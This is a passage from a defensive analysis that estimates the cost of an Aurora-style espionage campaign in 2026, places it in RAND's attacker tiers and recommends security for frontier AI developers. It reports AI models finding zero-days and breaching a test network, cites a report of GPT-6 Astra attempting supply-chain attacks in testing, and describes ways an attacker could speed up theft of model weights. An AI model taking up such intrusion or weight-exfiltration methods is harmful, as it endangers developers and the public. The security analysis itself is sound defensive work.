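Crowdfense, a broker that publishes its offers for exploits, offered up to $1.5 million in 2019 for one against Chrome on Windows, Cyber Defense Magazine reported. By 2024 its top offer for Chrome had doubled to $3 million, according to SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program*. SecurityWeek reported that the broker would pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for a sandbox escape alone.

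These are maximum prices for exclusive, fully working exploits. *What Is a Bug Worth?*, an essay on the market, warns against confusing advertised offers with completed sales and reports that intermediaries keep about 15 to 17% of the price. RAND's 2024 estimate of $500,000 for a Chrome exploit is more conservative, but it may not include the sandbox escape.

A range of $500,000 to $3 million is therefore reasonable for 2026. Both ends are 25 times the 2009 figures, and inflation explains only a small part of the increase. Aitel's guess in 2009 that the new memory protections would raise attackers' costs by one or two orders of magnitude now looks right, although sandboxes and growing demand also pushed up the price.

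The higher price changes who would use such an exploit and against whom. An attacker who pays $3 million for a chain has a strong reason to check each visitor before revealing the exploits, as ForumTroll's operators did. The Aurora attackers appear not to have checked visitors, and soon anyone could study their page.

### Automatic updates and login keys

Chrome normally downloads its own updates, so ForumTroll's attackers, unlike Aurora's, needed an exploit for the latest version.

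Google released a fix for the sandbox flaw on 25 March 2025, about ten days after Kaspersky first noticed the ForumTroll infections. Microsoft took about as long to fix the Aurora flaw, although its repair was already nearly finished. A longer exploit chain gives defenders more places to break it. Fixing the sandbox flaw blocked ForumTroll's whole chain, even though nobody outside the attackers' side had seen the first exploit.

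Hardware login keys would have hindered a later step, when the Aurora intruders used cracked passwords to enter the victims' VPNs. A hardware key is a small device that proves it is present by answering a new challenge from the genuine login service, so a cracked password alone is not enough to enter a VPN that requires one. An intruder who controls an employee's computer can still use any session the employee has already opened, and many internal Windows systems still accept passwords or their hashes. Keys therefore make it harder for an intruder to stop relying on Hydraq and log in as an employee, but they do little to protect the first computer.

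Attackers have responded partly by choosing other ways in. In Google's 2025 count, 43 of the 90 zero-days affected business software and equipment, including 21 in security and networking products. These products include firewalls and VPN gateways, which are exposed to the internet and often cannot run the software that companies use to detect intruders. State-sponsored spies concentrated on such devices. A group planning something like Aurora today might attack the VPN gateway instead of sending messages to employees.

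### AI systems that find flaws

Finding a flaw used to take a specialist weeks or months. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that, in OpenAI's own testing, its GPT-6 Astra model found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems without human help. OpenAI put the model in its highest category of cybersecurity risk.

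An outside test found rapid progress but also a limit. Irregular, a company that assesses AI models, set them attack tasks on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on tasks labeled hard than on those labeled medium, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for a model.

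Neither result gives a price for a complete Chrome exploit chain. An attacker would also have to pay for failed attempts and would need a model that does not refuse the work. Still, a group that once had to hire a rare specialist may now be able to replace some of that person's time with computing. This probably matters most to groups without one.

### AI systems that carry out intrusions

The evidence is stronger for the work inside a company's network. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger defences than the institute's earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models compromised it in every run they completed, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

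*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models started with a connection to the network but no login to its Windows systems. They had to obtain the password hash of the chief administrator's account in the research department's part of the network, which is close to what the Aurora intruders did in the fifth step of Stamos's pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

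Progress was fast. In April, AISI had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an easier test on a small, weakly defended network, and that it succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

The $168 needs several qualifications before it goes into an estimate:

- **Nobody was defending the network.** It had automatic protection on its computers, but no security staff or AI system responded to alarms.
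- **The models' safeguards were off.** A public user would have had to get around them.
- **The start was easier than AISI intended.** A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected servers directly.
- **One relevant defence was missing.** AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets in memory, because it did not work well in the simulation.
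- **The network was unusual.** It was small and had no real users or cloud services, and its software lacked the patches released from September 2026 onwards.

The lack of defenders matters most for a comparison with Aurora. The Aurora intruders could wait quietly for weeks, but a model that tries everything it can for 15 hours might set off many alarms. The $168 figure is still good evidence that the technical work of getting from a foothold to an administrator's password can now cost hundreds of dollars, compared with the thousands that a month of an operator's time cost. It is not a minimum for every network or a measure of the best an attacker could do, because AISI thought that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

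### What attackers and defenders have done with AI

Real attacks have so far been less impressive than the tests. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were pairing automated hacking tools, originally meant for testing a company's own security, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. This made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses. The tools were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future ones might not be. Basic good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

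NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) appeared a week later, in December, on the day AISI published its results. Its title is compatible with the agency's November statement, which described what attackers had done, because the title concerns what the newest models can do. An estimate for late 2026 should give weight to both, since attackers may need some months to get an equally capable model without safeguards.

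Defenders use the same technology to find and fix flaws. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, pointed out that large software makers were repairing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel's developers had patched more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In early November, officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting flaws.

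This affects how long an attacker can keep an exploit secret, as IT Brief New Zealand argues. At Ablon and Bogart's average of 6.9 years for one flaw, a chain of two lasts half as long, 3.45 years, if flaws disappear independently and at a steady rate. The chance of losing it during a six-month campaign is then

1 − e^(−0.5 ÷ 3.45) ≈ 13%.

If AI cut the average life of each flaw to one year, the chain would last six months on average, and the chance of losing it during the campaign would rise to 63%. The one-year figure is only an illustration. Even if AI made flaws cheaper to find, a dependable exploit might not cost less, because the attacker would have to replace flaws more often.

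Fixing a product is only part of defending a company. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if a model makes a mistake in someone else's network, but a company that lets a model shut down suspicious machines may interrupt its own business. Software makers have already gained a lot from AI, but a company with forgotten servers and reused passwords has gained less.

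### Patient deception

None of these changes removed the need to deceive people. ForumTroll's emails were in good Russian and matched the style of a real invitation, although Kaspersky suspected from mistakes in the group's other campaigns that its members were not native speakers. In some of those campaigns, the group needed no browser exploit because it sent malicious attachments disguised as scans and invitations.

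A language model can read thousands of public profiles and write a convincing message in almost any language, so simple targeted messages are cheaper to produce than they were in 2009, but elaborate deception may not be. Spending months winning an employee's trust takes far more deception than sending a link to a photo site, as the Aurora attackers did, though it may still cost less than a browser exploit.

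### The adjusted table

The 2026 estimate keeps the 22 victims and the monthly labour costs of the 2009 table, $3,000 in the low case and $10,000 in the high case, so that the difference reflects technology and not wages. It makes these new assumptions:

1. The attackers buy a complete browser exploit at the prices given above.
2. Better detection makes a backdoor harder to write and AI makes the programming easier, and the two effects cancel out. Server costs do not change.
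3. Research on each company's employees takes a tenth of a person-month with AI's help, or three person-months if the attackers spend a long time winning employees' trust.
4. In the low case, a person supervises an AI system for a week at each company and spends $250 on the model. In the high case, active defenders force the attackers to do the work by hand, as in 2009.
5. AI cuts the analysis of stolen material to a tenth of a person-month, or to three person-months where people must check most of it.

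| Work | 2009 | 2026 | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser exploit | $20,000–$120,000 | $500,000–$3,000,000 | Sandboxes and current browsers |
| Backdoor | $3,000–$60,000 | $3,000–$60,000 | None assumed |
| Servers | $300–$3,000 | $300–$3,000 | None assumed |
| Research on targets, per victim | $750–$10,000 | $300–$30,000 | AI in the low case, longer deception in the high case |
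| Operators, per victim | $3,000–$60,000 | $1,000–$60,000 | AI, if nobody is watching closely |
| Analysis, per victim | $1,500–$60,000 | $300–$30,000 | AI |
| **Shared costs (F)** | **$23,300–$183,000** | **$503,300–$3,063,000** | |
| **Costs per victim (v)** | **$5,250–$130,000** | **$1,600–$120,000** | |
| **One victim** | **$28,550–$313,000** | **$504,900–$3,183,000** | |
| **22 victims** | **$138,800–$3,043,000** | **$538,500–$5,703,000** | |
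| **Labour for 22 victims** | **39.5–292 person-months** | **10.9–270 person-months** | |

The midpoint for one victim, again a geometric mean, rises from about $95,000 to $1.27 million. The midpoint for the whole campaign rises less, from $650,000 to $1.75 million, because the attackers use one exploit against all 22 companies. The exploit now accounts for 93% of the campaign's low estimate and 53% of its high estimate, up from 14% and 4% in 2009. Over six months, the low estimate requires the work of about two people instead of seven.

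The exploit's price therefore decides most of the result, and it is also the figure that AI could change fastest. If an attacker could find and build the chain with AI for a tenth of the market price, the campaign would cost about as much as in 2009 in the high case and less in the low case. An attacker who persuades an employee to run a malicious program can leave the exploit out entirely:

| How the attackers get into 22 companies in 2026 | Low | High |
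|---|---|---|
| Browser exploit at the market price | $538,500 | $5,703,000 |
| Browser exploit at a tenth of the market price | $88,500 | $3,003,000 |
| No zero-day | $38,500 | $2,703,000 |

The last row uses the same success rate for deception as for a browser exploit, which overstates the attacker's chances. Running an unknown program is a worse mistake than opening a link, and a well-run company can block most such programs. Many groups that could have afforded a browser exploit in 2009 no longer can, but they can still try the other routes.

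## Which attackers a frontier AI developer should plan for

Measures that stop a lone criminal may do little against a state agency, so a company planning its defences needs to know which kinds of attacker could carry out an operation like Aurora. Companies that train the most capable AI systems also have an unusual asset to protect, their *model weights*. These are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

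### RAND's five tiers

RAND calls its capability tiers "operational capacity" categories and numbers them OC1 to OC5. Each describes the most an attacker can put into one operation.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Existing advantages | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
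| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

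Brass-Gershovich and colleagues left these definitions unchanged in 2026.

RAND's OC3 tier includes both employees with a grudge and groups of ten professional hackers. The employee has far less money and expertise than the hackers, but can already reach sensitive systems. RAND put them in one tier because a robust defence against either takes about the same investment, even though some of the measures differ.

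The tiers' budgets roughly match their staff costs. At $10,000 per person-month, ten people for six months cost $600,000, which is within the OC3 limit, and 100 people for a year cost $12 million, slightly over the OC4 limit. The tiers are therefore reasonably comparable to the estimates for Aurora, which also consist mostly of wages.

For each tier, RAND defines a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, at which a system can probably withstand most operations in that tier. The experts it interviewed agreed much more about what the lower three tiers could do than about OC4 and OC5, whose operations rarely become public.

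### Where Aurora falls

Operation Aurora's OC level depends on whether "one operation" means the attack on a single company or the whole campaign. Attacking one company in 2009 took an estimated $28,550 to $313,000 and 3 to 19 person-months. Both ranges fit within OC3's limits of $1 million and 60 person-months, assuming "several months" means six.

The campaign against 22 companies cost an estimated $138,800 to $3 million and took 40 to 292 person-months. The midpoints are about $650,000 and 107 person-months, so the cost fits within OC3 but the labour exceeds it. OC4 allows 1,200 person-months, more than four times the highest estimate. The campaign therefore belongs near the top of OC3 or the bottom of OC4.

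A developer should plan using the figure for the whole campaign. The attackers spread their effort over more than twenty companies, but a group that considered one AI company important enough could assign all its people to attacking it.

The upper limit is fairly firm, because even the high estimate for a hundred victims, $13 million, is only slightly above the OC4 budget and a small fraction of the OC5 budget. The lower limit is less certain. If the attackers already had the exploit, the cheapest attack on a single company would have cost only another $8,550, which an OC2 attacker could afford, but it would still have taken one person about three months, longer than the "several weeks" of OC2.

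These figures are the minimum the attackers needed. If Perlroth is right that they worked under contract to the Chinese government, they probably also had the legal cover that RAND attributes only to groups at OC4 and above. The group may therefore have been OC4, even though an OC3 group could have carried out the same operations.

### Attempts on AI companies' staff

In May 2024, attackers tried a first step similar to Aurora's against a leading AI developer. Proofpoint's *Security Brief* describes an email campaign against fewer than ten people, all apparently connected with a single American AI organisation. Proofpoint did not name the organisation, but it was almost certainly OpenAI. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) reports emails to its employees in the same month, with the same malware and attachment, "some problems.zip".

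The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help. The attachment contained a shortcut file. Opening the shortcut would have displayed a document listing plausible ChatGPT error messages while installing SugarGh0st, a backdoor that could run commands, take screenshots and send out files.

As in Aurora, the attackers approached a few chosen people and tried to install a backdoor, SugarGh0st, on their computers. However, they wrote as a stranger from a free email account, and they had no exploit, so an employee had to open the archive and then the file inside it. SugarGh0st was a customised version of an older backdoor already in wide use, and Proofpoint considered neither the malware nor the method sophisticated. One capable person could have done this in a few weeks, which puts the attempt in OC2, although a much larger group may have been behind it.

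Proofpoint found signs that the operators used Chinese, but could not confidently connect the campaign to a particular state's goals. It thought they probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, partly because they had asked to be connected with "technical personnel".

OpenAI learned of the emails from an outside tip. It contacted the targeted employees and found that its security controls had kept the messages out of their corporate mailboxes. The attackers had also written to personal accounts, which a company's mail filters do not normally cover. OpenAI said the attempts failed but gave no details of what happened to the messages sent to personal accounts.

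The public reports from 2025 and 2026 give clearer evidence of attempts to hack people who work around the AI companies than of attempts to hack the companies' own staff. In July 2026, a Chinese group emailed AI experts under the names of well-known people, including a former White House official, and invited them to join a fictitious advisory committee. Greig (2026), in *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*, explains that the first messages were harmless and meant to build rapport. Anyone who replied received a link to a fake Microsoft OneDrive login page. Reuters' *Chinese Hackers Impersonated Ex-US Official to Steal Emails From AI Experts* (2026) puts the number of targets at fewer than ten.

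Despite its headline, Greig's article lists targets who worked at universities, think tanks and law firms. The campaign still matters to AI developers. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the attackers also posed as an Anthropic employee. An attacker who takes over an outside expert's mailbox can also write to that expert's contacts at an AI company as someone they already trust, which is how the Aurora attackers reportedly approached Google's staff.

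Attackers have also tried to get hired. If hired, they would not need to trick an employee into clicking on anything. Before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a filing that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and that it expected more of them (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

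### The argument from Aurora

The case for treating Aurora as a minimum has three premises:

1. Aurora's attackers had the resources of a strong OC3 or weak OC4 group.
2. AI developers hold assets at least as attractive as those of Aurora's victims.
3. Such attackers are no weaker today.

If all three are true, developers should plan for at least this much.

The first premise is fairly secure because it depends only on the minimum the attackers needed. Even if "Aurora" was two groups that each attacked half the companies, the estimate for each group would move further into OC3 but stay within it.

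There is good evidence for the second. RAND cites training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. A thief who copied the weights would avoid those costs and need only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its structure, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. The thief could also remove the developer's restrictions and monitoring. Developers also hold their users' conversations, which might interest the kind of attackers who went after activists' Gmail accounts.

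A stolen model loses value when the developer releases a better one or another company gives away something nearly as good. An attacker who lacks the chips to run a large model also gains less from stealing it. These limits could deter some attackers, but a model does not have to be uniquely valuable to attract others. Aurora's victims included companies in finance and chemicals.

The third premise is true of the attackers' resources. RAND cites a statement to Congress in which the FBI's director implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. RAND also estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. Both figures are uncertain, and the FBI gave the first while asking for a budget. But even if the true numbers were a tenth as large, these states could staff and pay for many operations like Aurora. They are also adopting AI. In November 2025 Anthropic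 reported that it had disrupted an AI-led espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Firstpost's *China launched ‘highly sophisticated’ AI-led espionage campaign* (2025).

An attacker with the same resources may achieve less now, because defences have changed. Attacking one company with a purchased exploit for an up-to-date browser now costs an estimated $505,000 to $3.2 million, at least half of an OC3 budget. This is the strongest objection to the argument, but it applies only to attacks through the browser. By the same estimates, persuading an employee to run a malicious program, as the SugarGh0st operators tried to do, costs between $4,900 and $183,000. An OC2 attacker could afford the low end, though the attempt is more likely to fail.

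A security test in September 2026 also suggests that developers' defences have gaps. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that researchers at Hacktron AI, a security firm, used Claude, a commercially available AI model, to break into OpenAI and reach its private source code. As far as is known, they did not reach model weights, but private source code is what the Aurora attackers took from Google.

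One case cannot show how often such attacks happen. In its description of the tiers, RAND estimates that the most cyber-capable nations can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. If one in a hundred of those were aimed at a frontier AI developer, there would be one every year, and there are only a few such developers. The one in a hundred is a guess, but it seems low for companies whose technology governments consider strategically important.

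Aurora is also a case that the victims detected, and attacks that go undetected are probably better executed. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Planning from known cases will therefore tend to underestimate the threat. The interviews don't show by how much, and a security team could use secret attacks to justify almost any budget, so it is better to treat them as a reason to raise estimates of the threat somewhat.

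An attacker who can bribe an engineer or break into a contractor does not need a browser exploit. The experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered human intelligence (recruiting, deceiving or pressuring people) the highest-priority threat. The case for planning against a well-resourced group still holds, since such a group could use these routes too. But a developer who copies only the defences that would have stopped Aurora will be unprepared for attacks through insiders and suppliers.

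Whether a company should defend itself against an attacker also depends on what the defence costs and how much harm a theft would do. A developer whose models add little to what anyone can download might reasonably accept the risk. If a developer's model could help others carry out serious cyberattacks, much of the harm from a theft would fall on the public, so the developer's own losses are a poor guide to how much it should spend.

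A frontier developer should therefore plan for at least OC3 attackers across the whole company, and at least OC4 attackers when protecting its most capable models' weights. The case for planning against OC5 has to come from the value of the weights and what the most capable states are known to have done elsewhere, since Aurora is not evidence for it.

### The threats developers name

RAND noted in 2024 that developers' safety policies often set security requirements by the attackers a model should withstand, but did not yet include concrete plans for meeting them. A reader of such a policy needs to know whether it covers state groups that target the company specifically or only those that attack whoever is vulnerable, whether it covers employees working for a state, and when the protection must be in place. Without these details, a promise to resist "state-sponsored attackers" could mean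 OC3 or OC5.

In other documents, developers openly describe states as a threat. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its staff after they are hired. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it protects its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance". These statements show that the companies expect such attackers, but do not commit them to withstanding any particular tier.

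Their spending fits the warnings. Constantin summarises the Financial Times' findings:

- OpenAI has hired from the CIA, put an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years in charge of corporate security, and separated private meeting rooms from public ones.
- Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff for risks.
- Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

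Most of these measures protect buildings and guard against disloyal or coerced staff. They would have done little against Aurora, whose intruders never needed to enter an office. The companies presumably haven't neglected network defences, but prefer not to describe them.

### How long a theft takes

One difference between Aurora and the theft of a model favours the defender. Source code is small, while the weights of a frontier model took up terabytes even in 2024, according to RAND. The time needed to send S bytes over a connection that carries r bits per second is

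t = 8S ÷ r,

because a byte is eight bits. One terabyte is 10^12 bytes, so at 100 megabits per second it takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

| Speed | 1 gigabyte of source code | 1 terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| 100 megabits per second | 80 seconds | 22 hours |
| 10 gigabits per second | 0.8 seconds | 13 minutes |

A program that totals the data each computer sends to each destination would easily detect a 22-hour transfer at full speed. Encryption hides the content of a transfer but not its size, so the program would also detect an attacker whose traffic was much better disguised than Hydraq's.

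Detection helps only if someone acts before the transfer ends. Google's first alarm came on a Monday afternoon, and the team at first suspected only a stray employee. A 22-hour transfer that began with that alarm would have finished around the middle of Tuesday. In a data centre, where connections of 10 gigabits per second or more are common, the same transfer would have taken 13 minutes, and no human team can be relied on to investigate an alarm that quickly. A developer therefore needs a system that blocks large transfers automatically, or a connection too slow for them.

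The second approach starts with a transfer time and calculates the bandwidth limit from it. To make one terabyte take about 90 days, a developer has to limit the outgoing connection to about 1 megabit per second. RAND recommends limits of this kind at SL4, enforced by hardware so that an intruder who controls the server cannot switch them off.

A limit on each server is not enough if many servers hold the weights. An attacker who controls 100 of them can copy a different hundredth of the file from each and, at 1 megabit per second per server, have the whole terabyte in 22 hours. The limit has to apply to all the copies together, which is easier if there are few of them. RAND considers keeping the weights on a small number of monitored systems a precondition for many other protections, and places this at SL2.

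The servers that answer customers are harder to restrict because they have to send out a lot of data. Models produce text in tokens, which are pieces of words. At about four bytes per token, a connection of 1 megabit per second carries some 31,000 tokens per second, enough for about 600 people receiving 50 tokens per second each. A popular service has many more users than that, and an intruder could try to hide the model's weights among the answers. A developer can put strict limits on the machines used for research and storage, but on customer-facing servers it also has to check that what leaves is really text for a customer.

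The attackers could also shrink the file. Storing each weight with 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the transfer time from 22 hours to under six, but somewhat lowers the model's quality. Or they could transfer the file slowly. Aurora's intruders were willing to wait weeks for a password. A limit that holds for 90 days is therefore useful only if the company regularly searches for intruders within that time.

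Limits on outgoing data would not stop a repeat of the theft at Google, where the intruders took source code, because source code can still leave in a couple of hours at 1 megabit per second. The limits do even less to protect what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. They cite an estimate that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An employee can give away one of these techniques in a short conversation.

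### What to change, and what it costs researchers

A developer should assume that an attacker will eventually control at least one employee's machine, and should therefore keep model weights off employees' computers. At RAND's SL2, developers store weights only on servers. At SL3, researchers can use the weights only through software designed to prevent copying, and need a second person's approval for sensitive actions.

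The separation also has to cover accounts. If the servers that hold the weights accept the same administrator passwords as the office computers, an intruder who copies the Windows password database, as the Aurora intruders tried to do, can use it to reach the weights. Those servers need their own accounts, and the few people who manage them should preferably use separate devices for that work.

This is probably the most useful change and the most disruptive to research. Researchers can no longer copy a model to their own machine to find out why it misbehaves, and those who study individual weights have to ask for new functions whenever the approved software lacks one they need. Suppose approval takes half an hour and each of 500 researchers needs it twice a week. If they can do nothing else while they wait, the company loses 500 hours a week, the work of about 12 people. Researchers can usually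 do something else, so the real loss is smaller, but the interruptions also slow them down.

AI coding assistants make it harder to keep restricted material from employees who are not supposed to see it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal assistant with access to much of the company's code could reveal such material to them. An intruder on one of those employees' computers could use the assistant to get the same material. The assistant should have no more access than the person using it, though this makes it less helpful for work that spans several teams.

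A frontier AI developer should log DNS requests and outgoing traffic. DNS logs helped Google and iSEC's clients find infected machines, and totals of outgoing data would reveal a large theft. Logging itself does not slow researchers down, but AI companies routinely move huge datasets and models, so a simple alarm for large transfers would go off constantly. To prevent false alarms, researchers would have to register large transfers in advance, which takes a few minutes each time. They also give up some privacy, because the logs show which websites they visit. The company can help protect their privacy by limiting who may read the logs and deleting them after a fixed period, as long as that period is longer than an intruder is likely to stay hidden.

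Stamos advises limiting what overseas offices can reach. At an AI developer, this could exclude researchers abroad from the most interesting projects or make them wait for a colleague in another time zone to run an experiment. It could also push good people to leave. Applying the same limits at headquarters is fairer, and it is safer because an attacker who finds the overseas office closed off will try another one, but the limits then burden staff everywhere.

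**Developers should help staff protect their personal accounts.** The SugarGh0st emails went to personal as well as corporate addresses, and Aurora's attackers studied employees' social network profiles. A developer can give employees hardware security keys for their private accounts and a contact for reporting suspicious messages. A key would defeat a fake login page like the one in the July 2026 campaign but not a malicious attachment, so employees should also keep personal mail off any computer that can reach the model weights. Carrying a second device for this is inconvenient but hardly affects research. Because the company should not monitor private accounts, it depends on employees to report what they receive, and they are more likely to do so if nobody is punished for having clicked.

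Background checks and monitoring for people with access reduce the risk from false applicants and coerced employees, but they delay hiring and can make colleagues suspicious of one another. Suppliers with access need similar scrutiny, which limits the outside software that researchers can use without a review.

Security measures become much more burdensome at the higher levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe protecting insights against OC4 and OC5 attackers with isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, some of which may be impossible without a government's help. They suggest that a developer could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. Aurora's attackers took source code, so a developer that makes this choice should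 expect to lose some of its methods to a similar group.
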